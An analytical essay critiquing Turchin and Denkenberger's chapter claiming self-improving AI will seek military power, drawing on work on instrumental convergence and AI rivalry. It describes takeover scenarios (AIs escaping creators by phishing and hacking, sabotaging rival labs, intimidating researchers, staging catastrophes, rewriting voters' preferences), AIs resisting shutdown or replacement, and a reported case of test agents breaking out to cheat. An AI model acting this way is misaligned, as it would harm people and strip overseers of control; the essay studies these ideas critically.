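# Turchin and Denkenberger on military AI as a goal of self-improving AI

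## The chapter, its background and what it means by militarization

*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* is a 2018 book chapter by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, two researchers who study global catastrophes. They consider what a self-improving artificial intelligence would do about its rivals. Turchin worked at the Science for Life Extension Foundation. Denkenberger listed affiliations with Tennessee State University, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters.

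The chapter is number 25 of 28 in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy edited for Chapman & Hall. Eleven of the chapters reprint older texts, by Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil among others, and the other 17, including this one, were new. Yampolskiy also suggested the topic, and Turchin and Denkenberger thank him for it. The full text is on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, with small changes from the printed version.

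Turchin and Denkenberger argue that any self-improving AI with global goals will try to acquire the means to defeat its rivals, even if its makers gave it benevolent goals. The strength and form of this tendency depend on how fast the AI improves and how many rivals it has. National militaries will meanwhile move towards the same kind of system, and the two developments will merge and raise the risk of a global catastrophe.

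### Self-improvement, takeoff and convergent goals

A self-improving AI raises its own abilities or builds more capable successors, and each gain helps produce the next. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026), and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

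Writers on AI safety use "takeoff" for the period in which a self-improving AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff may be fast ("hard") or slow. Turchin and Denkenberger judge its speed relative to the rate at which other teams produce their own AIs, not by the calendar alone. A three-week takeoff would be fast if the nearest competitor were two years behind, but slow if the competitor were two days behind. Turchin and Denkenberger use "young AI" for a system that is improving itself but is not yet superintelligent, and is short of time.

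In late 2026, AI does a good deal of the work of building its successors, though people still direct it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while staff set the priorities and judge the results. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that models were improving at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

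The "convergent goal" in the chapter's title refers to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals. An agent pursues instrumental goals as steps toward its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. An AI meant to cure a disease and an AI meant to make paperclips would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it.

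The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the best-known early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that any goal-seeking system will do better if it understands and improves its own workings, so it has a reason to do both. As it improves itself, it will tend to make its goals explicit in a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the system values them) and to act more like the rational agent of economics. Almost any change to this function would lead the system's future self to pursue something else, which is a loss by its present standard. It will therefore protect the function from modification and its measurements of success from corruption. Omohundro also derives tendencies to avoid harm to itself and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls all of these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless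 someone explicitly counteracts them. He wrote the paper partly to show engineers what to design against.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a list of five convergent goals in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Turchin and Denkenberger take it over:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's values from changing
- cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning leads to better decisions whatever the goal
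- technological perfection, which covers faster hardware, more efficient algorithms and better engineering
- resource acquisition

The last of these is the most relevant to war. *Basic AI drives*, on the LessWrong Wiki, explains that an AI with almost any goal could use time, space, matter and free energy for extra hardware, backups and protection.

Turchin and Denkenberger propose adding militarization, which is on neither list, and derive it largely from goals already listed. They argue that an AI must deal with whoever could destroy it if it wants to survive, and with whoever now holds the available resources if it wants all of them. Any doubts about convergent goals in general therefore apply to their argument too, and some critics reject the whole idea of such goals.

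### Why earlier writers passed over the subject

It is a little surprising that there was still room for such an addition ten years after Omohundro made his argument. Turchin and Denkenberger blame two assumptions for the gap.

One view that Turchin and Denkenberger address is that the first superintelligent AI will be "infinitely stronger than any of its rivals". They attribute this to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, though "infinitely" overstates Bostrom's view, which requires only a decisive advantage. The reasoning is that self-improvement accelerates, so a small lead grows into a huge one, and the leader can then defeat everyone else with barely visible actions. Most authors would not call such actions military, because nobody perceives any harm and no tanks or missiles are involved. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that this will happen only if several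 conditions hold at once, concerning the speed of self-improvement, the distance between competing teams, and what they call the "environmental level of AI", which seems to mean the strength of the AI that everyone else already has.

Turchin and Denkenberger give three replies to the other assumption, that a superintelligent AI would handle any weapons it built carefully, so the overall danger to the world would fall. First, an early self-improving AI will not be superintelligent at first, and it may arm itself before it can predict the consequences better than people can. Second, if several AIs appear, the world becomes more complex and harder for all of them to predict. Third, a war between two superintelligences could be catastrophic however able each of them is.

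Some of these replies are stronger than others. The point about the young AI doesn't depend on there being a second AI. A single system facing its own makers and a few nuclear states could blunder into violence in the weeks or months before it becomes wise enough to avoid it. How much this matters depends on how long that period lasts. The points about several AIs and about wars between superintelligences assume that no system has pulled far ahead. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubted that assumption, and a reader who expects one AI to pull far ahead has no reason to be persuaded by these points.

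Turchin and Denkenberger do cite work from 2009 onwards on arms races between the teams or countries that want to build the first advanced AI, but they found no account of the arms that an AI would acquire for itself once it existed.

### The definition

Yampolskiy, who suggested the topic, had already addressed it in a 2016 paper with Federico Pistono. He thought an AI was unlikely to build its own military infrastructure, because that would make it highly visible. It would more likely seize existing nuclear weapons or make very small and sophisticated weapons, perhaps biological ones. Turchin and Denkenberger respond by redefining militarization as the "creation of instruments able to kill the opponent or change his ...", along with "a set of the strategic postures", "designed to bring victory in a global domination game". An AI can meet this definition without building barracks or tanks.

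The part about killing and changing the will comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832. Turchin and Denkenberger cite his remark that war is a continuation of politics by other means, which they take to mean achieving goals by using power on the opponent instead of negotiating. They also take from him a distinction between two kinds of war. In a war for limited aims, one side wants to change the other's will. In a total war, it wants to crush the enemy completely or, in the words they quote, to make him "politically helpless or militarily impotent". They think the two kinds overlap, since threatening an opponent's existence is the most effective way to change his will. They see mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked, as the culmination of this. They therefore regard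 hardware, casualties and suffering as only byproducts of war. They define war by its effect on the opponent's will and existence, so tanks can have non-military uses, such as putting out fires on oil rigs, and a false news story can be a weapon.

This definition follows Clausewitz less closely than it seems to. He defined war as an act of force and meant physical force, a condition that Turchin and Denkenberger drop. He also thought that political dealings continue after the fighting starts. The words "without negotiations" also seem to conflict with the chapter's abstract, where Turchin and Denkenberger list greater bargaining power as one reason an AI would arm. The two statements are compatible if the definition describes what a weapon could do when talks fail and leaves its owner free to use it as leverage until then.

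The strategic postures come from Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who wrote *On Thermonuclear War*. A posture is a standing arrangement of forces, together with the plans and threats that accompany it, such as keeping enough missiles hidden in submarines to strike back after a surprise attack. A posture can work for decades without any fighting, so including postures means that an AI may count as militarized because of how it has positioned itself, well before it hurts anybody. Turchin and Denkenberger regard nuclear deterrence theory as an existing study of how superhuman rational agents might deal with one another, and complain that writers on AI safety have hardly used it. Kahn's agents were governments, which may not be fully rational, but the complaint was fair for 2018.

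The closing phrase about global domination could apply only to the postures or also to the instruments, an ambiguity that matters later. If it applies only to the postures, anyone who builds a tool for killing or coercing an opponent militarizes, however local the conflict. Otherwise, the tool must be part of a bid for world power. The rest of the chapter is mostly about AIs that make such a bid, which favours the second reading.

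Turchin and Denkenberger say they are discussing a large system closer to general intelligence, not autonomous weapons in the usual sense, meaning drones and other machines that select and attack targets without a human decision. Narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, can run those weapons. More than a thousand scientists had signed an open letter against them before the chapter appeared, though Turchin and Denkenberger suggest they may be the safest part of military AI. Armed forces also use, or will use, AI for planning, logistics, early warning and cyberwar. These uses differ from the militarization drive in whose purpose the system serves. A general staff buys a planning system to win wars, while the militarization drive concerns an AI that turns to weapons because they would help with its assigned task, which may have nothing to do with war. The chapter uses "military AI" for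 both, so readers have to check which one is meant.

### Trying the definition on cases

Turchin and Denkenberger discuss a superintelligent AI that releases clouds of nanobots, hypothetical robots too small to see, which disable every nuclear missile on Earth and kill nobody. They are sure that this action, though it looks peaceful from outside, is an act of war for the nuclear power. They seem right, but their definition does not quite cover the case. The nanobots have not killed the opponent, and its government may be as determined to retaliate as before, even though it no longer can. They have made it "militarily impotent", Clausewitz's phrase for the aim of total war. Adding "disarm" alongside "kill" would improve the definition.

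Some cyberattacks count as militarization and others do not. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that stops rival teams by erasing their hard drives and slipping errors into their code. If it does so to remain the only advanced AI in the world, it meets every part of the definition, with the rival project as the opponent that it kills. A real case from the summer of 2026, which others have since discussed as an example of convergent goals, is different. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The incident led OpenAI to pause part of its training. But the agents were after access and a passing grade, and they showed no sign of trying to destroy Hugging Face, bend its will, or rule the world. Their attack was therefore not militarization on the narrow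 reading, and it is doubtful that it was even on the wide one.

Mass persuasion is harder to classify. An AI might send every voter in a country tailored messages until the majority no longer wants to restrict it. This changes the opponent's will without negotiation, and Turchin and Denkenberger count fake news and the "mass rewriting of human preferences" among the instruments of war. But an honest campaign with good arguments also changes people's will without negotiation, so the definition does not distinguish the two. Elsewhere in the chapter, they remark that the victims of even the subtlest attack lose the ability to influence the future according to their own goals, which may help. People convinced by an argument keep that ability and can later change their minds, while people whose preferences an AI has rewritten cannot. This would be a workable test, although Turchin and Denkenberger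 do not propose it, and it would be difficult to apply to a real influence campaign.

The last case is a firm that drives its rivals out of business with better and cheaper products. It does not negotiate with them, and in a sense they die. On the wide reading of the definition, it is hard to explain why this is not militarization. The thesis that a self-improving AI will militarize then means only that it will compete, which hardly anyone would deny. On the narrow reading, the firm is not militarizing as long as it wants a large market share and not the world. But then an AI could in principle behave like the firm, and Turchin and Denkenberger have to show why an AI with large goals could not be content with that.

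## Why a self-improving AI would seek military power

Turchin and Denkenberger never number the steps of their argument, but it comes down to five premises:

1. The AI improves itself and wants to go on existing.
2. Its goals have no limit in space or time, or at least cover the whole surface of the Earth.
3. Goals this large conflict with those of people, states and other AIs.
4. The surest way to prevail is to gain power over every rival, including rivals that may appear later.
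5. Gaining that power requires militarization.

On this view, an AI that behaved like a firm and settled for a large market share would leave someone else able to destroy it or take what it needs.

In one passage, Turchin and Denkenberger say that a wish for long-term existence is enough to lead an AI to seek military power, even without a large goal. This claim would apply to nearly every AI, but it is hard to defend, because an AI may need to survive only until it finishes a task, and its easiest way to survive may be to stay useful to people.

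### Whom the AI would have to defeat

Turchin and Denkenberger announce four kinds of enemy and then list five:

- The AI's owners or creators could switch it off. To escape, it would have to talk somebody round or find flaws in the software that confines it, and it might come to resemble a cyberweapon that combines phishing with hacking.
- Nation states hold most of the world's power, so the AI would have to take it from them. If it were far ahead, it could disarm them with nanobots. But states are adopting cyberweapons and AI too, and a smaller gap could mean a more violent conflict.
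- Other teams could build a rival AI, and the AI's own creators could start a second copy with different goals. Besides sabotaging code, the AI might telephone researchers late at night to disrupt or intimidate them. This task is probably more urgent than disarming states, and it would lead the AI to develop hacking ahead of its other abilities.
- Other AIs, if any exist, might be its equals. It would need either a growing lead over them or the means to fight a war against them.
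- Hypothetical enemies include an AI that somebody builds later and aliens that the AI might meet in space. They would call for a permanent defence, even if the AI had no actual rival.

The argument that an AI would come into conflict with humans is strongest for its creators. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), law professor Peter Salib points out that an AI is more valuable to a company the more reliably it does what the company wants, so the company will switch off or retrain an AI that does something else. Either would hinder the AI's present goals, which gives it a reason to resist or copy itself elsewhere. This holds for modest goals as well as large ones, though escaping one company is a much smaller aim than ruling the world.

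The hypothetical enemies are the weakest item on the list. An AI could never rule them out, so it would always have a reason to arm, but we can't infer from them how much of its resources it would devote to arming.

### Goals with limits

An AI whose only goal is to run one city's water supply until 2040 has no obvious reason to fight a nuclear power. Turchin and Denkenberger set such AIs aside because they think an AI without a subgoal of world domination will probably have little effect on global events. This is a claim about which AIs will matter, so it doesn't show that AIs in general are driven to seek domination.

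The argument is also doubtful as a claim about which AIs will matter, because an AI can do serious damage without a plan for world power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes that a number of such events have made the cybersecurity risk from current AI undeniable.

A better reply is that limits are hard to specify. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of a powerful AI tasked with cleaning the dust from exactly one room. It might use a large share of the world's resources to check its work again and again, because it can never be quite certain that it has finished. So a limited goal is safe only if the AI also limits the effort it puts into reaching that goal.

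### Trade or seizure

Some writers expect a powerful AI to leave people alone because the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to test this idea. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a utility function that adds up the value it places on each region's final state:

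U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent can carry resources from one region to another. Suppose it doesn't care what happens in region i and can extract resources there without any lasting loss. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes taking them. If the agent does care about the region, this holds only if the gain elsewhere exceeds Δuᵢ, the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility.

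Abundant resources elsewhere do not protect the inhabitants, since the agent can take those and theirs as well. It will spare them only if taking their resources would consume more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be true on Earth, where a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

Turchin and Denkenberger cite Benson-Tilsen and Soares in support, quoting their prediction that rational agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than force would. But the prediction also implies that an AI will trade whenever trade gains it more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares tie seizing resources to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the AI gain far more than it could from trade, in a way that people could not prevent. A young AI facing several nuclear states has no such advantage. Their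 model also covers opponents who fight back only if the agent can already predict how its actions will turn out in the regions where those opponents live.

The best reply is probably that even an AI that prefers to trade will get better terms if it has weapons, and that weapons will discourage others from robbing it. That seems right, but it only explains why an AI would arm itself while continuing to trade, as most states do, and not why it would try to conquer others.

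### Power over everyone

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its final goals. He defines power as the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, a rational agent will never do worse by choosing it. But most real choices give up one kind of control for another. An agent content with most outcomes wants the power to avoid the few worst, while one that is hard to please wants to be able to secure the few best. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose.

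Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many powers, where seeking more power is risky and rules out other things the agent may want. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is the exception, because no position is better for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

The drive for power is easiest to predict in an AI that could take nearly everything, but such an AI would have the least need for violence, which complicates Turchin and Denkenberger's argument. They acknowledge that an AI with its own nanotechnology could likely dominate the world without killing anyone. Violence is more likely between rivals of similar strength, and it is hardest to predict whether such rivals would seek total power. They might still arm themselves, but out of fear of each other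 rather than a drive for power.

An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so that each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, and an AI with plans for the whole Earth can expect to face such conflicts fairly often.

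### Attempts to prove that AIs will seek power

A co-author of the chapter once mentioned it in an online discussion of work by Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, and said it explored a similar idea. Another commenter replied that the two were quite different, because Turner tries to prove formally that instrumental convergence holds, while the chapter assumes it and applies it to military strategy. The commenter was right, so the strength of proofs like Turner's matters to the chapter's argument.

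Turner explains his results in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent moving between states and collecting rewards.) In his simplest example, an agent can eat candy now or wait and choose later between chocolate and a hug, and it keeps whatever it ends up with forever. If we assign the rewards at random and the agent cares a lot about the future, each of the three endings is equally likely to be the best, so waiting is the right choice for two thirds of possible reward functions. Shutdown resembles the candy because it is one ending among many. It will rarely be the best, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In May 2023 Turner added a note calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic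 picture of the role reward functions play in training.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", would make power-seeking an existential threat. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

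Thorstad finds that Turner's theorems mostly concern shutdown, and that Turner and his colleagues only conjecture the further step to taking resources from everyone else. He also thinks that counting reward functions is a poor guide to behaviour. If we add to the model a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, the same theorems imply that most agents tend to go there and stay.

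Some of his other evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer that had to cure cancer as fast as possible. The answer was no. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do with real means.

Tarsney, who wrote partly in response to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, says that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent AI will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair argument for taking precautions, but a 50/50 chance is too low to support Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that any course of AI development converges on military AI.

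### What counts as a weapon

Turchin and Denkenberger define militarization broadly enough to include persuasion and hacking. This makes it easy to believe that an AI seeking power over its rivals will militarize, because it would have hardly any other way to get that power. But the harms they warn about, such as nuclear war and blackmail with doomsday weapons, come from violence or the threat of it. An AI that gained power by mass persuasion would fit their definition but might cause none of these harms.

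Turchin and Denkenberger's best argument is that a young AI has little time, so it will prefer simple and brutal plans, which take less computation to work out. They add that its technology will be crude, and that it may be able to do little more than provoke a nuclear war or make a fairly simple biological weapon. This is plausible for an AI that has already decided to eliminate its opponents, but less convincing as a reason to choose violence in the first place. Hacking is already within reach of current AI, and a weak AI that starts a war could lose the electricity and hardware it runs on.

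### Benevolent AIs and minds that maximize nothing

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even a benevolent AI would seek military power. To protect everyone from other AIs, it must be able to reach everyone, and its route to world power will look much like that of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would prefer not to hurt anyone, but if its success is in doubt, it may calculate that sacrificing lives maximizes expected utility. For example, if it expects to save ten billion people by winning, then on a simple count, raising its chance of winning by one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, and it would accept any smaller number of deaths to do so.

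Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the communists who accepted a small number of victims for the future happiness of billions. There turned out to be millions of victims, and the ideal society never arrived. This is a good warning, but an AI that knew this history would have to count it as evidence that such calculations go wrong. Its makers could also try to give it an aversion to killing or to seeking power. Tarsney grants that a strong enough aversion could outweigh any instrumental reason. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, but people trying to build a benevolent AI would not choose its preferences at random.

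Some minds have many aims and no single quantity to maximize. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, such a mind will either lose the competition and disappear or temporarily behave like a maximizer with military goals. They compare this change to civilians putting on uniforms in wartime. Such a mind can act like a maximizer in war because victory and defeat are easy to measure, and the resources a side controls roughly indicate its progress.

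Yet countries at war usually keep some of their laws and other aims, and many small countries have survived by joining an alliance or staying out of the fighting. An AI with many aims could do the same. It would have to dominate or disappear only if the contest were for everything and could have just one winner, which is disputed.

### Value drift

Turchin and Denkenberger also think that a militarized AI might not return to its original goal. A system tends to rely on abilities it has already developed and tested, so an AI that is better at violence than at negotiation will probably choose violence. Its military parts may work to preserve themselves, as a country's arms industry does when it lobbies the government. And because another enemy could always appear, the AI would always have a reason to put off disarming. Their main example is the Soviet Union, which declared workers' welfare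 its priority but spent an enormous amount on its armed forces instead.

This is hard to reconcile with goal-content integrity, because an AI that protects its values from change should notice the drift and stop it. The Soviet analogy offers little help, since Soviet generals and factory directors had their own careers and budgets to defend. A single AI with a single goal contains no groups with their own interests, though one made up of many copies and subsystems might.

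Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a rational AI would keep its military preparations in balance, but they doubt that foresight is enough when there are several rivals, since scientists predicted the nuclear arms race in 1945 and could not prevent it. Their discussion of unbounded goals elsewhere in the chapter gives a stronger reason for doubt. An AI that wants as many happy people as possible might postpone creating any until it has secured most of the universe, and keep postponing almost until the universe ends. Nobody would benefit from its values, and goal-content integrity would not prevent this because those values would not have changed.

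### Would it improve itself at all?

Goal-content integrity also complicates the premise that the AI improves itself. Turchin and Denkenberger write that an AI can either change its own code while running, which risks a crash, or improve a copy and then test it. They expect a military AI to work on copies, because the changes it could safely make to itself while running would bring less of an advantage.

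But the improved copy may be more intelligent than its parent, and it may resist if the parent tries to shut it down after a failed test. The parent then has the same problem with its child that people had with the parent. It must pass on its goals, keep the ability to shut the child down, and prevent the child from shutting it down first. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that a theory of AI safety is a convergent goal. They see some hope for people in this, since a parent might treat people well in the expectation that its child will treat it the same way. That depends on the child reasoning as its parent does, and the parent can't be sure that it will.

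Salib, whose paper first appeared online in 2023, starts from the same problem and concludes that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to improve themselves. For example, an AI might learn in training to value bending metal into paperclips because bending earned it rewards. If it trained a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor might find that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI valued bending and would now have a stronger rival for the metal. Even an exact copy would be a competitor if each AI valued only the metal it bent itself.

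What happens next depends on the order in which AIs learn to recognize this danger, improve themselves and align their successors. Salib thinks they will probably learn these skills in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will stall at roughly human level until somebody solves alignment, at least if the AIs have any say.

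The more common view is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. It appears in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Some improvements are also safer for the AI than others. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, though he thinks getting it would be slow and people might notice.

No stall is visible so far, even though AI now helps build its successors. Conitzer asked an AI to train a small language model from scratch, and it did so from a single prompt. When he asked it to improve the model, it seemed eager and tried many kinds of changes. But this small model was no threat to it, and people still decide what to build in the companies, so Salib's prediction has not really been tested.

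Turchin and Denkenberger would probably say that competition will overcome any reluctance. Conitzer has analysed this choice as a game between two players. He has companies or countries in mind, but the players could also be AIs. Starting self-improvement brings a player a benefit of 1, and each process that anybody starts costs both players an expected r in damage. One player's payoffs are then:

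| | The other starts | The other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Refrain | −r | 0 |

If r is 3/4, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by starting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If r is 3/2, both refrain. But if the danger is shared, so that two processes are no riskier than one, each player gets 1 − r when both start. With r at 3/2, it is then stable for both to refrain or for both to start. A player that expects the other to start may as well start too, since holding back alone will not prevent the damage. So even AIs that greatly fear self-improvement might go ahead with it if they do not trust each other.

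Salib thinks that AIs could build this trust more easily than people can, because there might be few of them and they might be able to read each other's code. They would still have to deal with human laboratories, which would go on building stronger models and retiring old ones. He suggests that the AIs could corrupt the researchers' data, add bugs to their code and damage their hardware. Turchin and Denkenberger expect much the same from an AI that is fighting rival teams. If Salib is right, an AI that refused to improve itself would still have a reason to attack the people who might replace it.

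## Rival AIs, arms races and the wars the chapter describes

Most of the wars Turchin and Denkenberger describe require two AIs of similar strength. Whether two such AIs would exist depends on how many teams are trying to build a self-improving AI and how long a takeoff lasts.

### One AI or several

Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that succeed at random moments within one year, and estimate a median gap of around eight hours between the first and second successes. That figure is closer to the mean gap than to the median, which is about 6.1 hours. If n teams finish independently, the chance that the gap exceeds a fraction x of the year is (1 − x)ⁿ, and the mean gap is 1/(n + 1) of a year. For 1,000 teams, the mean is 8,760/1,001 hours, or about 8.75.

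They add that most of the world's AI teams were working on narrow AI, so a smaller number is more realistic. The last column below gives the chance that a second team starts before the first AI finishes a three-week takeoff.

| Teams | Mean gap | Median gap | Second AI within three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 days | 75 days | 16% |
| 10 | 33 days | 24 days | 45% |
| 1,000 | 8.75 hours | 6.1 hours | nearly 100% |

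With ten teams and a takeoff of one day, the chance is only about 3%. But real teams do not finish independently. The best-funded team may be well ahead of the rest, but laboratories also copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, which brings their finishing times closer. A team that hears of a rival's takeoff may also launch its own AI before that AI is ready.

Once two AIs are improving, the lead may grow or shrink. Bostrom expects it to grow, because he thinks further improvements will become easier. Yampolskiy has argued that progress in intelligence may be logarithmic, which would shrink the lead. If an AI's ability after t days is log t, and the leader started ten days before the follower, the lead on the follower's day t is log(1 + 10/t). That is 0.69 on day 10 and 0.10 on day 100. Under exponential growth the absolute gap widens, but the ratio between the two AIs' abilities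 stays the same. If the ratio is what counts in a war, a lead grows only when improvement is faster than exponential. The follower might also catch up by learning from the leader's failures or by spying, as the Soviet Union did through the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

Turchin and Denkenberger give two historical examples of close races, both with wrong dates. They say that Bell and Gray filed telephone patents within two hours of each other on March 7, 1876, but the filings were on February 14, and Bell received his patent on March 7. They also say that the Soviet probe Luna 15 tried to land on the Moon three days before Apollo 11. It launched three days before Apollo 11 and crashed on July 21, 1969, the day after the American astronauts landed. Both races were still close, but two hand-picked cases are weak evidence of the usual gap. The first Soviet atomic bomb, for example, came four years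 after the American one, even with Fuchs's help.

### From two states to two AIs

A race between AIs could also grow out of a race between states. Turchin and Denkenberger quote Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which a character predicts where the American-Soviet arms race will lead. Once weapons have reached their limit, the character says, only the brain of the command staff will be left to improve. Nobody can improve a human brain, so each side will build a strategic computer. As in chess, a computer that sees ten moves ahead will beat one that sees eight or nine.

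In Lem's novel, each side's computer needs ever more data and ever more say over the economy. If it requests loans to produce more steel and a parliament stops to debate them, the other side may gain the lead, so parliaments lose their power to decide. Each computer's first demand is to be made larger. People end up as pawns in a game between two machines, which Lem's protagonist considers worse than nuclear war. Turchin and Denkenberger say they are presenting the passage to English readers for the first time, though an English translation of the novel came out in 1974.

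In Lem's argument, each government gives up control because it fears falling behind, so the machines don't need any drive of their own. But the argument works only if a short delay is very dangerous, which is more plausible in a crisis than in a debate about steel.

Turchin and Denkenberger expect that even if many AIs appear at once, they will tend to settle into two camps through force or alliances. They point to two-party politics, Apple and Microsoft, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi, but these examples are weak evidence. Duverger's law, which they cite, concerns elections where only the leading candidate wins a seat and votes for small parties are wasted. Nothing similar forces AIs to join up. Military alliances are a better comparison, but as they admit, China acted mostly independently in the Cold War.

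### A staged catastrophe

A young AI in a slow takeoff may have many rivals, some of them copies of itself, and may not know where they all are. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it could cause a global catastrophe to stop new rivals from appearing, if it had its own energy source and a safe location. It might start a nuclear war or a pandemic, or spread a computer virus that affects all existing robots.

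An AI that can power and repair itself after civilization has collapsed must already control a good deal of industry, so it is no longer young. The plan would also work badly against the most dangerous rivals, because a pandemic kills researchers but not AIs, and another AI may have made the same preparations. It makes more sense as a way to stop people from building a rival later.

An accident seems more likely to me than a plan of this kind is to succeed.

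Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the AI might build narrower systems to fight for it and then halt because of a bug in its self-improvement. Those systems could go on killing people with nothing left to order them to stop.

### Two benevolent AIs

Two AIs that both want the best for people might still disagree about which of them would provide it. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that if their goals were identical, one AI would switch itself off, and that if their goals were merely similar, the two would merge or cooperate. But one may suspect the other of lying. If the AIs cannot all prove that they are cooperating, Turchin and Denkenberger expect all of them to arm. A war could kill people who live near the hardware, or people whom one AI attacks because the other values them.

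Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, have studied how rival AIs might avoid conflict. In a 2014 paper that the chapter cites, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

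Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The programs' logical system can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both programs find it. FairBot does not cooperate with an opponent that would defect, so such an opponent cannot exploit it.

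FairBot needs to predict only its opponent's actions, not its ultimate goals, so two AIs might cooperate without proving that they are benevolent. Turchin and Denkenberger object that an AI could show its rival fake code, which is a serious problem. Nobody can prove much about today's AIs either, because they are networks of billions of numbers. A self-improving AI would also soon be running different code from the code its rival had examined.

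### When rivals would settle

States often mistrust each other but stay at peace, so mistrust alone does not cause war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the bargaining model of war to AI and humanity. The model can also be extended to two AIs.

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d and the winner takes the rest. If A's chance of winning is p, A expects p(1 − d) from war and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Together they expect 1 − d, so some peaceful division is better for both. If they are evenly matched and war destroys 20%, each expects 0.4, and both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war.

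Wars still happen, partly because the sides may disagree about their chances of winning. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely between AI and humanity, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, there are no similar earlier wars, and both sides have reasons to bluff. Two AIs might reason more alike, but the other difficulties would remain.

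Whether two sides go to war depends largely on how destructive the war would be. If it would destroy more than half of what they are fighting over, both would do better to make a deal, even if each is certain it would win. But an AI with an unbounded goal may be fighting over the whole reachable universe, and ruining the Earth would destroy almost none of that. Slight overconfidence could then be enough to cause a war. This also applies to a benevolent AI that takes into account everyone who might ever live.

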